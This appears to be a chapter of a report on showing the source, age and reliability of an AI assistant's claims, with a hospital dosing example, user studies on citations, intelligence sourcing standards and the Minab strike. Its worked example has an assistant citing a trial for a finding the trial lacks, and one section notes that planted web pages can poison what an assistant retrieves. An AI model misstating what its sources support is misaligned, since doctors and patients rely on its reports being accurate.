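The other version puts the evidence beside each claim:

| Halve the dose, because: | Source and date | Value or passage |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's kidney function is 28. | Laboratory result 5531, blood drawn 3 March (9 days ago) | Estimated filtration rate: 28 |
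| Doctors halve the dose when kidney function is below 30. | Dosing guideline, 2025 edition | "Halve the dose if the filtration rate is below 30." |
| Patients in a trial had fewer bleeds at the lower dose. | Trial report, 2021 | "Drug levels in the blood were lower on the half dose." |

The doctor can't see either of the recommendation's two faults from the numbered links alone. If she opens the first, she will find the date of the blood test. The third leads to a trial report that doesn't contain the finding, but she would have to search the whole report to be sure of that.

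The second version shows that the reading is nine days old, and the last row shows that the passage is about drug levels, not bleeding. Neither version shows the newer reading of 41, but the date gives the doctor a reason to look for one, and the list of systems the search left out would show her where to look.

### What the layouts cost

The second version takes up several times as much screen space as the first. This is tolerable for three claims, but fifteen would give the doctor a page of quotations to read. *Development of a digital tool to support overview in complex patient cases* reports that clinicians responded better to curated summaries than to text copied from notes. One compromise is to show the value, the date and a single sentence for the claims that the decision depends on, and leave the rest one click away. Replacing the quotations with summaries would save more space, but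 each summary would be another claim to check.

Anything beside the text also divides the reader's attention, which is how He and Liu explain the sidebar's poor results with few citations. The hospital's recommendation has only three citations, so its evidence should appear in the same row as the claim, not in a separate panel that the doctor has to match to the text.

A finger can't hover on a touchscreen, and a phone has no room for a sidebar. Participants in He and Liu's study used a wide window with the chatbot on the left and the essay on the right, so the results shouldn't be applied to a tablet on a ward. There, the best substitute is probably a tap that opens the passage directly below the claim.

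In urgent decisions, the doctor may have no time to open a source. At 103 seconds per visit, as recorded with the gradients, opening one source for each of forty prescriptions would take more than an hour. Reading a date already on the screen takes a second or two. The designer should therefore show the few facts that could reverse the decision directly on the screen, and put the rest behind a click for later review.

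Some users can't judge the source even when they have time. A patient reading the same recommendation may not know whether nine days is old for a kidney reading, and a passage from a trial report may impress her even if she doesn't understand it. The gradients' short explanations might help, but a language model writes them, so they can be wrong in the same way as the answer. It is better to tell these users in ordinary words what the source is and how old it is, and to name a person who can interpret it.

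### Choosing a layout

In the table, "experiment" means that researchers compared the layout with an alternative and measured the quality of people's work. None of those experiments involved a clinical decision.

| Situation | Suitable layout | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Combining many sources on a wide screen | Sidebar aligned with the claims | Experiment (He and Liu), in essay writing |
| Checking single sources while writing | Hover card | Experiment (He and Liu), with a weaker result |
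| Revising a text based on research papers, as a trained reader | Steps from claim to excerpts for and against, then to the paper | Experiment (Kambhamettu and colleagues), with 20 people |
| Reading a summary of a long patient record | Click on a sentence to open the note at the matching line | Judgement, with favourable usability ratings (Parambath and colleagues) |
| Deciding on a recommendation that rests on a few claims | Passage, date and value beside each claim | Judgement |
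| Working on a phone or tablet | Tap to open the passage under the claim | Judgement |
| Deciding urgently | Decisive values and dates in view, with nothing to open | Judgement |
| Reading without the knowledge to judge the source | Plain description of the source and its age, with a person to ask | Judgement |
| Meeting a claim that has no source | "No source recorded" where the passage would stand | Judgement |

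## Showing how old, reliable and independent a source is

The citation for the kidney reading of 28 is correct, but the reading is out of date. To judge a source, the doctor needs to know its age, who is responsible for it, whether other sources disagree, and whether those sources are independent of it. Software can show most of this beside the claim if the system has recorded dates, versions and derivations.

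### Age

The date of the fact, here the blood draw, is the most important one to show. The label should also give the date of retrieval and state whether a newer version exists:

> Kidney function was 28 in blood drawn on 3 March, 9 days ago. The result was retrieved on 12 March at 10:15. The main database has no newer result. The ward system was not searched.

A publication date is a poor substitute for the date of the fact, since a 2021 trial report may describe patients treated in 2015. For guidelines and other documents with editions, the label needs three possible values: "newest edition", "newer edition exists" and "not checked". Without "not checked", an unchecked document looks current.

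Information goes out of date at different rates. Kidney function can change within a day in a very ill patient, a guideline may hold for years, and a date of birth doesn't change. So clinicians should set an age limit for each kind of information, and the software should highlight the information's age only when it exceeds that limit. If every result from yesterday turns amber, doctors will soon ignore the colour. The label also needs the calendar date, because a printout will still read "9 days ago" a month later.

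### The Minab school strike

Out-of-date records contributed to one of the worst American targeting errors in decades. On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were current and former US officials, some of them involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry.

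The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football field a year later. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system separate from the targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that later reviews of the building did not change the database. A "last reviewed" date would therefore have made the entry look more current than it was, so the date shown should be that of the newest observation supporting the entry.

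Military staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI platform that combines more than 150 data inputs, though the reports don't trace the error to AI. Officials said some staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

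The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the speed of the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. They spoke anonymously, so it is hard to know how much each cause mattered. But the gap between the two systems is the same as the one in the invented hospital, and a screen could correct the staff's misplaced expectation. If software does not check whether its records are current, users should be told so plainly. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target.

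### Authority

A source's authority depends on the claim it supports. The laboratory is the best source for the patient's test result but has no special authority on the dose. A general badge such as "trusted source" hides this difference. Naming the issuer and its role is more useful, as in "National dosing guideline, 2025 edition" or "Leaflet from the drug's maker". The label for a trial should also show whether the journal has retracted the report.

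Naming the source of advice can change how people use it, even when the quality of the advice stays the same. Narechania, Endert and Sinha tested this at Georgia Tech in *Guidance Source Matters* (2025). Participants chose the relevant columns of an unfamiliar dataset for a business report. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups could request up to ten prepared suggestions, seven relevant and three irrelevant. These were attributed to an AI in one group, a human expert in another, a group of analysts in the third and nobody in the fourth. The fifth group received no suggestions.

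People used and checked the suggestions differently depending on the attribution. Those who believed the advice came from an AI reported gaining more confidence from it, but also more regret about relying on it. Before the task, people thought less of advice with a named source than of advice with none. Some of these results are self-reported, and the task had no fixed number of columns to choose, so they don't show which attribution leads to better decisions.

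Hiding that an AI wrote a recommendation to avoid such effects would be dishonest. The designer can instead put the evidence next to the assistant's name, as in "Assistant's conclusion, from one laboratory result and one guideline", so that the user can react to more than the name.

### Disagreement and empty searches

If two sources disagree, the screen should show both values with their dates. Suppose the assistant had found the newer kidney reading:

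> Main database: 28 (3 March). Ward system: 41 (11 March). The dose depends on which is current.

Averaging them would give 34.5, which neither test produced. The label's last sentence matters because many disagreements don't affect the decision. If the readings were 20 and 24, both would be below the guideline's threshold of 30, and the doctor could spend her time on something else.

The software should also show whether it searched a system and found nothing, tried to search it and failed, or never searched it. "No newer result found" is reassuring only if the search covered the place where a newer result would be. If the search of the ward system times out, the screen must not show "no newer result".

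### Source descriptors for intelligence analysts

Intelligence Community Directive 206, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) dates to 22 January 2015, requires US intelligence analysts to describe their sources in a set form. It remains on the official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

The US Intelligence Community's directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to add an endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source. The endnote identifies the source and its date, and it should lead to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. The analyst also adds a source descriptor, a short account of whatever affects the source's quality or credibility, such as its age, access to the facts, expertise, motives, possible bias or possible deception.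 One reason to write a descriptor is that the information is much older than the publication that contains it.

The descriptor is prose and has no levels. For the hospital's trial report, with invented details, it might look like this:

> This trial, published in 2021, covered 240 patients aged 50 to 70 who were treated from 2015 to 2017. The drug's maker paid for it. It measured drug levels in the blood and did not record bleeding.

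The last sentence would expose the assistant's unsupported claim about bleeding. The directive also strongly encourages a single summary of all the sources, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most, and which corroborate or contradict each other. On the hospital's screen, a one-line summary above the claims would be enough: "The dose depends on a single 9-day-old kidney reading that no other source confirms."

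Prose can express things that a score can't, but it takes longer to read, software can't easily sort it, and its quality depends on the writer. Reviewers may disagree about whether an analyst has described the sources well. The evidence on such disagreement concerns a companion directive, number 203, which sets wider standards for analysis. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* argues that ratings under those standards are at least fairly reliable and that training can improve agreement substantially. But in another exercise, individual raters were unreliable even after training, and only the combined ratings of three or more people were dependable.

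If a language model writes the descriptors, the designer could adopt the directive's rule for intelligence and diplomatic sources. Under that rule, the analyst takes the descriptor from the source document and gives a reason for any substantial change.

### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it. The code uses a letter to rate the source and a number to rate each piece of information, so an unlikely report can get a poor rating even if its source is good. The levels below come from *Admiralty Scale*, an online repository that stores them as tags for software. The examples are invented.

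| Letter | Source reliability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | The hospital's laboratory, with years of accurate results |
| B | Usually reliable | Another laboratory that occasionally mixes up samples |
| C | Fairly reliable | A patient who remembers most of her medicines |
| D | Not usually reliable | A home testing device that often misreads |
| E | Unreliable | A device that its maker has recalled as faulty |
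| F | Reliability cannot be judged | A clinic the hospital has never dealt with |

| Number | Information credibility | Example, for a kidney reading of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | A second sample, tested elsewhere, gave 29 |
| 2 | Probably true | Last week's reading was 31 |
| 3 | Possibly true | Last month's reading was 45, and the patient has since been ill |
| 4 | Doubtful | Last week's reading was 60, and the patient is well |
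| 5 | Improbable | Two other samples from the same day gave 90 |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | The patient has no earlier readings |

A busy doctor shouldn't have to decode "A2", so the screen should show "Source completely reliable. Reading probably true." F means the source's reliability is unknown, and 6 means the same for the reading's truth, so colouring the scale from green at A to red at F would make a new clinic look worse than a faulty device.

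The code requires two separate judgements, but Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that raters mostly assigned matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Readers also have trouble interpreting the ratings. Samet (1975) asked US Army captains to compare pairs of rated reports and, in another task, to assign a probability to each rating. In a third of cases, their answers to the two tasks were inconsistent or ambiguous. Mandel and colleagues (2023) found that analysts' judgements were less stable when one rating was high and the other low, as in A5 or E1, which are the cases where a two-part code is useful.

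The more serious limitation for the hospital is that the code doesn't rate age separately. The result of 28 came from a good laboratory and was correct on 3 March, so it could be rated A1 and still lead to the wrong dose.

### GRADE

Many organisations that write medical guidelines use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. They use it to rate the certainty of a whole body of evidence about one outcome, such as bleeding. The same set of trials can therefore have a high rating for one outcome and a low rating for another.

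| Level | Meaning | Invented example for "fewer bleeds at the lower dose" |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate | Several large trials agree |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could differ substantially | The same trials, but all in younger patients |
| Low | It may differ substantially | One small trial in younger patients |
| Very low | It probably differs substantially | A few doctors' reports of single patients |

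Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatment, traditionally starts at low. Raters then lower the level for flawed methods, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs of unpublished studies. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. A small trial that measured drug levels gives only indirect and imprecise evidence about bleeding, so its rating could fall from high to low. The screen could show "Low certainty: small trial, measured drug levels instead of bleeding".

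The certainty level should always come with the reasons for it. Raters have to judge how serious each problem is, so two competent panels can rate the same trials differently, and the reasons show readers where the panels differed. Critics also object to starting observational studies at low certainty, especially for rare harms, which most trials are too small to detect. Users may misread "low certainty" as "probably false", when it means that the size of the effect could turn out quite different.

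GRADE can't be used to rate a single patient's blood test. Where a guideline already gives a GRADE rating for the same outcome, the hospital should copy it. For everything else that could change the decision, it should use a dated sentence describing the source. The Admiralty code better suits organisations that receive many unverified reports from sources they know to varying degrees.

### Counting one report several times

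Five news articles that copy one report are one source. Readers who miss this can become far too confident, and a short calculation shows by how much. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × strength of the report

where the strength is how many times likelier such a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds start even, at 1 to 1, and each report has a strength of 4.

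| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 1 × 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One report and a copy of it, counted correctly | 1 × 4 × 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The same two, treated as independent | 1 × 4 × 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Five copies, treated as independent | 4⁵ | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

A copy multiplies the odds by 1 because it would appear whether or not the original was true. A partial copy is stronger evidence than a copy but weaker than an independent report. If a journalist repeats the report but also makes one phone call of her own, her article might have a strength of 1.5 and bring the odds to 6 to 1.

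The Admiralty code is vulnerable to this mistake because its top rating for information is "confirmed by other sources". Software that counts documents would give that rating to any claim that people copy often enough. It should first group the sources that share a sample number, a dataset or long stretches of wording, then display the group as "5 articles, 1 original report". This check will miss some copies, particularly if someone has paraphrased the original without naming it. A safer label for sources whose origins are unclear is "5 articles, independence not established".

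### An assistant that repeats what the user knows

The same double counting can happen between a person and an assistant. Suppose the doctor writes "poor kidney function" in a note, and the assistant reads the note and tells her that the patient has poor kidney function. She may take this as confirmation, although the assistant is only repeating what she wrote.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this problem in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, which MIT publicised on 30 November 2026. In the model, a person and an AI each hold evidence about a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Trust, β, is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount. "Correlation neglect" means treating the overlapping evidence as independent.

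For someone who ignores overlap entirely, a weak AI lowers accuracy whenever

λ > 1 − β/2

A person who fully trusts the AI can do worse with it than alone if she already has more than half of its evidence. How weak the AI's evidence must be for this to happen depends on the overlap. At 90% overlap, it happens when the AI's evidence is less than 80% as informative as hers.

However, the loss in accuracy is small. By the paper's formulas, if a person is right 76% of the time alone, an AI whose only evidence is a third of hers lowers that to just under 75%. If the AI has the same evidence as she does, her answer never changes, but she counts the evidence twice, so odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. For the hospital, this false confidence is probably the greater danger, because a doctor who feels that sure will not order another blood test.

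Kong and colleagues applied the model to an existing experiment, ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, saw an answer from one of two AI models, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61% on the first answer to 82% on the second. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Trust was about 0.285, and at that level the model predicts harm only if overlap exceeds 0.86. The data therefore contain no example of the predicted harm, and they show that workers did not ignore overlap completely.

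The larger problem in this data was misplaced trust, with workers trusting the AI too little. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for workers who had its help. When workers disagreed with it, they adopted its answer about 70% of the time. In a simulation by Kong and colleagues, a rule that adopted its answer in 92% of these cases raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, probably because the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) presents the 2.6 points as an improvement achieved in a test, but the researchers didn't adjust any worker's trust.

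These workers were not doctors, and both AI models are old. People can also underuse good advice on average and still accept too many errors, as the medical experiments found. The result is mainly a reason not to assume every user needs to trust the system less.

In MIT's own announcement, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, Zewe (2026) suggests an interface that shows a radiologist the AI's uncertainty and prompts her to look elsewhere when its agreement might wrongly reassure her. Software usually can't detect in advance that her diagnosis is wrong, but it can often trace where the assistant's statement came from. A label such as "From your note of 10 March" would stop her from mistaking her own words for confirmation. The assistant could also list unopened material first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) goes further and recommends withholding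 a weak AI's advice when its information overlaps so much with the person's that double counting outweighs the benefit of anything new.

### Planted and machine-written sources

Anyone who can publish a page that an assistant might retrieve can plant a false claim on that page, and publishing the claim on five sites makes it look corroborated. Language models have made this easy. Even an honest machine-written summary can mislead in a similar way, because it repeats older material under a new date.

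Software that tries to detect machine-written text misses some of it and wrongly flags some human writing, so a label should not depend on it. The label should instead show who takes responsibility for the page and whether the page leads back to original data. If neither is clear, the Admiralty code's "reliability cannot be judged" is an accurate label.

MeriTalk reports that a US intelligence standard of December 2024 extends the sourcing rules to material from generative AI tools. A sample citation by the software vendor Babel Street includes the name of the AI platform and the full prompt. The same prompt can produce a different answer the next day, so the record also needs a saved copy of the output. Directive 206 already requires agencies to keep a record of sources that can change, such as internet posts, for at least a year.

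The hospital has a simpler defence than most organisations because it can restrict the assistant to guidelines and trial reports that its own staff have approved, and label anything from the open web as unreviewed.

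## Judging whether visible sources help users catch errors

Showing the source and date of every claim doesn't tell a hospital whether its doctors make fewer mistakes. Studies of visible sources have measured whether sources make people trust an answer more, whether people open them, and whether people reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. Only the last measure shows whether sources improve decisions. If sources increase trust in right and wrong answers equally, they make overreliance worse.

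### Whether sources raise trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people recruited online to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one or five. Some participants got real citations, which a program found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others got random citations from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and hovering over it showed a web address.

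Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations earned no more trust than one. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with real ones, but more than answers with none. A link to an unrelated page could therefore make an answer look better supported.

But the effect was small. The test statistics imply that the number of citations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust. The researchers also appear to have analysed about 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

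A much larger experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* also found small effects. The 5,151 participants, American adults who regularly used AI, each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation on a phone. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100. Under the answer, they saw source icons, one of three displays of the AI's confidence, or nothing. For some of those who saw source icons, the answer itself was also worded confidently or doubtfully.

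The display accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in how people rated the answer's accuracy, their trust and their overall impression. People reported significantly more trust with source icons than with a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than with no display.

Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.63. The researchers attached high- and low-confidence labels to right and wrong answers alike. Participants who saw some sign of the AI's confidence rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so the labels affected ratings about as much as whether the answers were right.

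The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, and the differences in trust between the displays disappeared. This is weak evidence against showing sources, because people who already know an answer is wrong don't need an icon to help them judge it. Doctors aren't told the right answer before they sign a prescription, so the small effect found before participants were told is the relevant one. And since participants saw only screenshots and couldn't open any sources, the experiment tested only the appearance of having them.

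### Whether people open the sources

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that included them, or just under 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. Participants could see a citation's address by hovering over it, so these checks may not have involved reading the cited page.

People who checked an answer's citations trusted that answer less. Ding and colleagues see this as support for the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But the finding is a correlation, so people may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or doubted it because of what they found.

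People describe themselves as more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* also reports a survey of 1,000 American AI users, in which 94.7% said they verified a chatbot's answers some of the time but not always. Only 14 said they always did. Reviewing the AI's sources and searching online were among the most common methods. The survey is compatible with the experiment, since someone who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time.

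Reminding users to ask for sources may help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer three factual questions. ChatGPT often gave no sources unless asked, and at first participants rarely asked. They received sources in 17 of 48 tasks. In a second round, the researchers gave them examples of follow-up requests, and they received sources in 30 of 47 tasks.

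How often people read the sources limits how much the sources can help. If a user reads the source for a share *r* of wrong answers, catches a share *k* of those she checks, and catches a share *b* of the rest, then

share of errors caught = *r* × *k* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose a user catches 80% of errors when she reads the source and 25% when she doesn't. If she reads one source in ten, she catches 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 31% of errors. If the passage is already on the screen and she reads nine in ten, she catches about 75%. If they are behind a link she never clicks, she catches only 25%, however good the sources are. The real benefit could be larger if people tend to open sources when an answer looks suspicious, or smaller if wrong answers look so plausible that nobody thinks to check them.

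### Whether people catch more wrong answers

In the first round of the ChatGPT sessions, the model's first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and participants accepted it in 9 of them. It was right in 34 tasks, and participants rejected it in one of them. Across both rounds, participants checked sources in 30 tasks. In 7 of these, ChatGPT was wrong but the participant reached the right answer, and in 4 others the participant accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer.

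One question was about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT's answer used the wrong board size, and a participant who had first thought the answer was correct noticed the mistake after looking at the sources. This shows how a source can help, but the numbers are tiny and participants chose when to check.

Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. Participants answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each participant saw both right and wrong answers in four formats: with an explanation, with links to sources, with both, and with neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

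Law and colleagues report that people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones when sources were available. Explanations could lead people to rely on wrong answers, but an inconsistency within the explanation reduced this. According to *When Should I Trust This?*, the sources also made people more confident, and checking them improved people's decisions about when to rely on the AI but did not eliminate overreliance.

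The experiment probably tested sources under favorable conditions. Participants had nothing else to consult, so they had more reason than usual to open the links. Half of the answers were also wrong, although nobody told participants this.

### Passages compared with explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of supporting material. They showed 162 people answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants marked each as correct or incorrect.

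One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program had ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model. The researchers report each group's accuracy and how often it accepted the AI's answer, and these figures are enough to estimate the error rates. If a group judged a share *a* of the answers correctly and accepted a share *s* of them, then

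share of wrong answers accepted = (0.3 + *s* − *a*) ÷ 0.6

The last two columns of the table come from this kind of calculation, so they are estimates.

| Supporting material | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
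| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and people given passages took less time. But explanations led people to accept more than half of the wrong answers, far more than in the other two groups. Passages made people sceptical, so they rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones.

A designer who looked only at overall accuracy could choose badly. If these error rates held in the hospital, where 60 of the 2,000 monthly recommendations are wrong, doctors shown explanations would accept about 36 wrong recommendations and reject 37 right ones. Doctors shown passages would accept 12 wrong ones and reject 308 right ones. Doctors would make far fewer mistakes in total with explanations, 73 compared with 320, but would accept three times as many wrong doses. Passages are still the better choice where rejecting good advice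 does little harm.

Real doctors would surely have different error rates. The participants were members of the public, and people may become less suspicious when only 3% of answers are wrong. The example still shows why the overall score is a poor guide when errors are rare.

The design of the explanations probably made them more misleading than necessary. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued against wrong answers instead. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so participants had good reason to treat a justification as a judgment that the answer was correct. A program that actually compared the answer with the article might mislead fewer people. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that argue both for and against the answer.

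The explanations also raised participants' trust in the AI that had produced the answers. It averaged 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people who saw passages and 4.1 for those with the full article. Participants trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted their passages or articles, so a questionnaire about trust in the supporting material would not have revealed the problem.

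Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For short facts, such as the location of the study, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. They also scored higher than those with passages, but this difference was not statistically significant. A few paragraphs can leave out something a summary needs, and people with passages were more inclined to reject such answers. So a passage may be enough to support a kidney reading, but a claim about a whole trial should also link to the full report.

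Irons and colleagues excluded articles if a participant had hardly opened the supporting material or had rushed the judgements. Their results therefore show how well people judge answers when they look at the evidence, but not how often they would look.

### Citations for calculated figures

Law and colleagues tested their citations, which use a panel to show the steps in calculating a figure from data. They ran two experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. Participants rated the accuracy of ten statements about an online shop on a scale from −3 to +3. One group saw only the statements, another also saw program code with its output, and the third saw the citation panel.

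All ten statements in the first experiment were right. People with citations rated them 2.55 on average, compared with 2.44 for people with code and 0.93 for people with neither. These ratings can't show whether citations help people judge accuracy, because a display that made people believe everything would have scored just as well.

In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. One gave a ratio as over 2,000 when the true ratio was 1,844.

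| Shown with the statement | Average rating of right statements | Average rating of wrong statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Citation panel | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

Citations seem to have greatly helped participants catch errors, but the panel also marked every wrong claim and the conflicting number in red. Participants may have found the errors by looking for red rather than by checking the sources.

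The group shown code is a better test of visible evidence, because nothing pointed those participants to the errors. They still rated wrong statements much lower and right statements much higher than people who saw no evidence did, even though 16 of the 30 had no coding experience or were beginners. The evidence was on the screen in both groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have opened it. It also measured opinions about accuracy, and Law and colleagues caution that someone who doubts a claim may still not know how to correct it.

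When the chatbot made mistakes, people with the citation panel rated its overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 for people with code. The lower rating may be sensible, since the chatbot got four statements in ten wrong. A designer who measured success by trust would have chosen the code, even though people noticed fewer errors with it.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Research on transparency, meaning displays of how a system reached its advice, has produced conflicting results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a benefit, while Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, warn that transparency can increase harmful reliance. Neither study tested citations, but both are relevant to whether showing more of the basis for a recommendation helps.

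| | Choosing vehicles (2024) | Pricing cars (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 131 students, after training and 20 practice decisions | 200 people recruited online |
| Task | Choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, 200 times | Decide whether a car is worth more than $15,000, 12 times |
| Right advice | 75% | 50% |
| What transparency added | The numbers behind each step, which users could compare with a map | An account of how features of the car affected the AI's estimate |
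| Feedback | After every decision | None |

In the vehicle study, greater transparency led students to accept more of the right advice but not to reject more of the wrong advice. They also decided faster and became more inclined to agree with the system. The paper's title is accurate, because the students did get better at telling good advice from bad, but all of the improvement came from relying more on good advice. That kind of improvement would do little to help a hospital catch wrong doses.

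The car study does not clearly show that explanations did harm. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, and counted how often they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. People who saw explanations made about 0.3 more of these mistakes each over twelve cars (a correlation of 0.105), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The stronger result is that participants who felt the AI was more transparent switched answers more often, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The two associations were almost the same size (standardised coefficients of 0.173 and 0.174).

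Matschak and colleagues split the first association into two opposing parts. Apart from its links to trust and responsibility, perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches (−0.255). But participants who saw the AI as more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and these two tendencies together were associated with more harmful switches (+0.428). The two parts add up to 0.173. This account is plausible, since a person who feels less responsible has less reason to check. But participants answered the questions about transparency, trust and responsibility after pricing all the cars, so someone who had followed the AI several times may have described it as clear and competent to justify that choice.

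The two studies conflict much less once their results are separated this way. Neither found that randomly assigned transparency helped people reject wrong advice, and both link transparency to greater trust.

The remaining difference is that only the students became better at accepting right advice. The most likely reason is that they could see a map as well as the system's display. When the system missed a factor such as rain, the factor was absent from the display but still visible on the map. An explanation of how mileage affected a price estimate gives people no independent way to find out what the car is worth. The students also had more practice, a bonus for good performance and feedback after each decision. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, it isn't possible to tell from these two alone what caused the improvement.

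Whether a display looks useful in an experiment can also depend on how accurate the advice is. Suppose a display raises people's acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice by ten percentage points. If 75 of 100 recommendations are correct, people gain 7.5 correct decisions and lose 2.5, so the display looks useful. If only 50 are correct, the gains and losses cancel out and the same change in behaviour looks useless.

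The vehicle study also tested whether showing the system's confidence helped. Students rejected more wrong advice when the system was only "somewhat" confident, but they also rejected more right advice. The confidence labels did not improve their decisions overall, which is another reason to show evidence the user can check.

### Two accounts of when sources help

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets the user verify the answer. On this view, a citation is useful when the source lets the user determine whether the claim is true. For example, a user can check whether a reading was 28 against a laboratory record, but not against a page that only discusses kidney disease, however reputable its publisher.

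Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a different account, in which people check an answer when checking costs them less than it gains. A simple way to express this is that a user checks when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is her estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal the error, *L* is what she would lose by missing it, and *c* is the cost of checking.

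Suppose a doctor thinks 3% of recommendations are wrong and expects a check to reveal 80% of errors. If each missed error would give her an hour of extra work, a check would save her 0.03 × 0.8 × 60 minutes on average, or about 86 seconds. She would read a date on the screen but skip a source that takes two minutes to open and read. If the assistant improved so that only 1% of its recommendations were wrong, the average saving would fall to 29 seconds, which may be one reason why people examine accurate systems less. The calculation also omits the patient, for whom a wrong dose could be far worse than an hour of extra work, so a doctor who checks as often as seems worthwhile to her can still check too rarely for the patient's safety.

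The accounts lead to different predictions about citations. If citations help by letting people verify claims, changing the source's content should change how many errors people catch. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, moving the same source closer to the claim or raising the stakes should change how often they look at it.

| Result | Does the source let users verify the answer? | Is checking worth its cost? |
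|---|---|---|
| People checked citations for about 10% of answers | No prediction | Fits, since they had little to gain |
| Source icons did not raise trust significantly above no display | Fits, since an icon verifies nothing | No clear prediction |
| People caught more errors with passages than with a model's explanation | Fits | Poor fit, since explanations took less time to use |
| People distinguished right from wrong statements better with code in view | Fits | Fits, since nothing had to be opened |
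| Explanations of car prices gave no significant benefit | Fits, since users could not verify the price | Fits, since checking would have revealed little |
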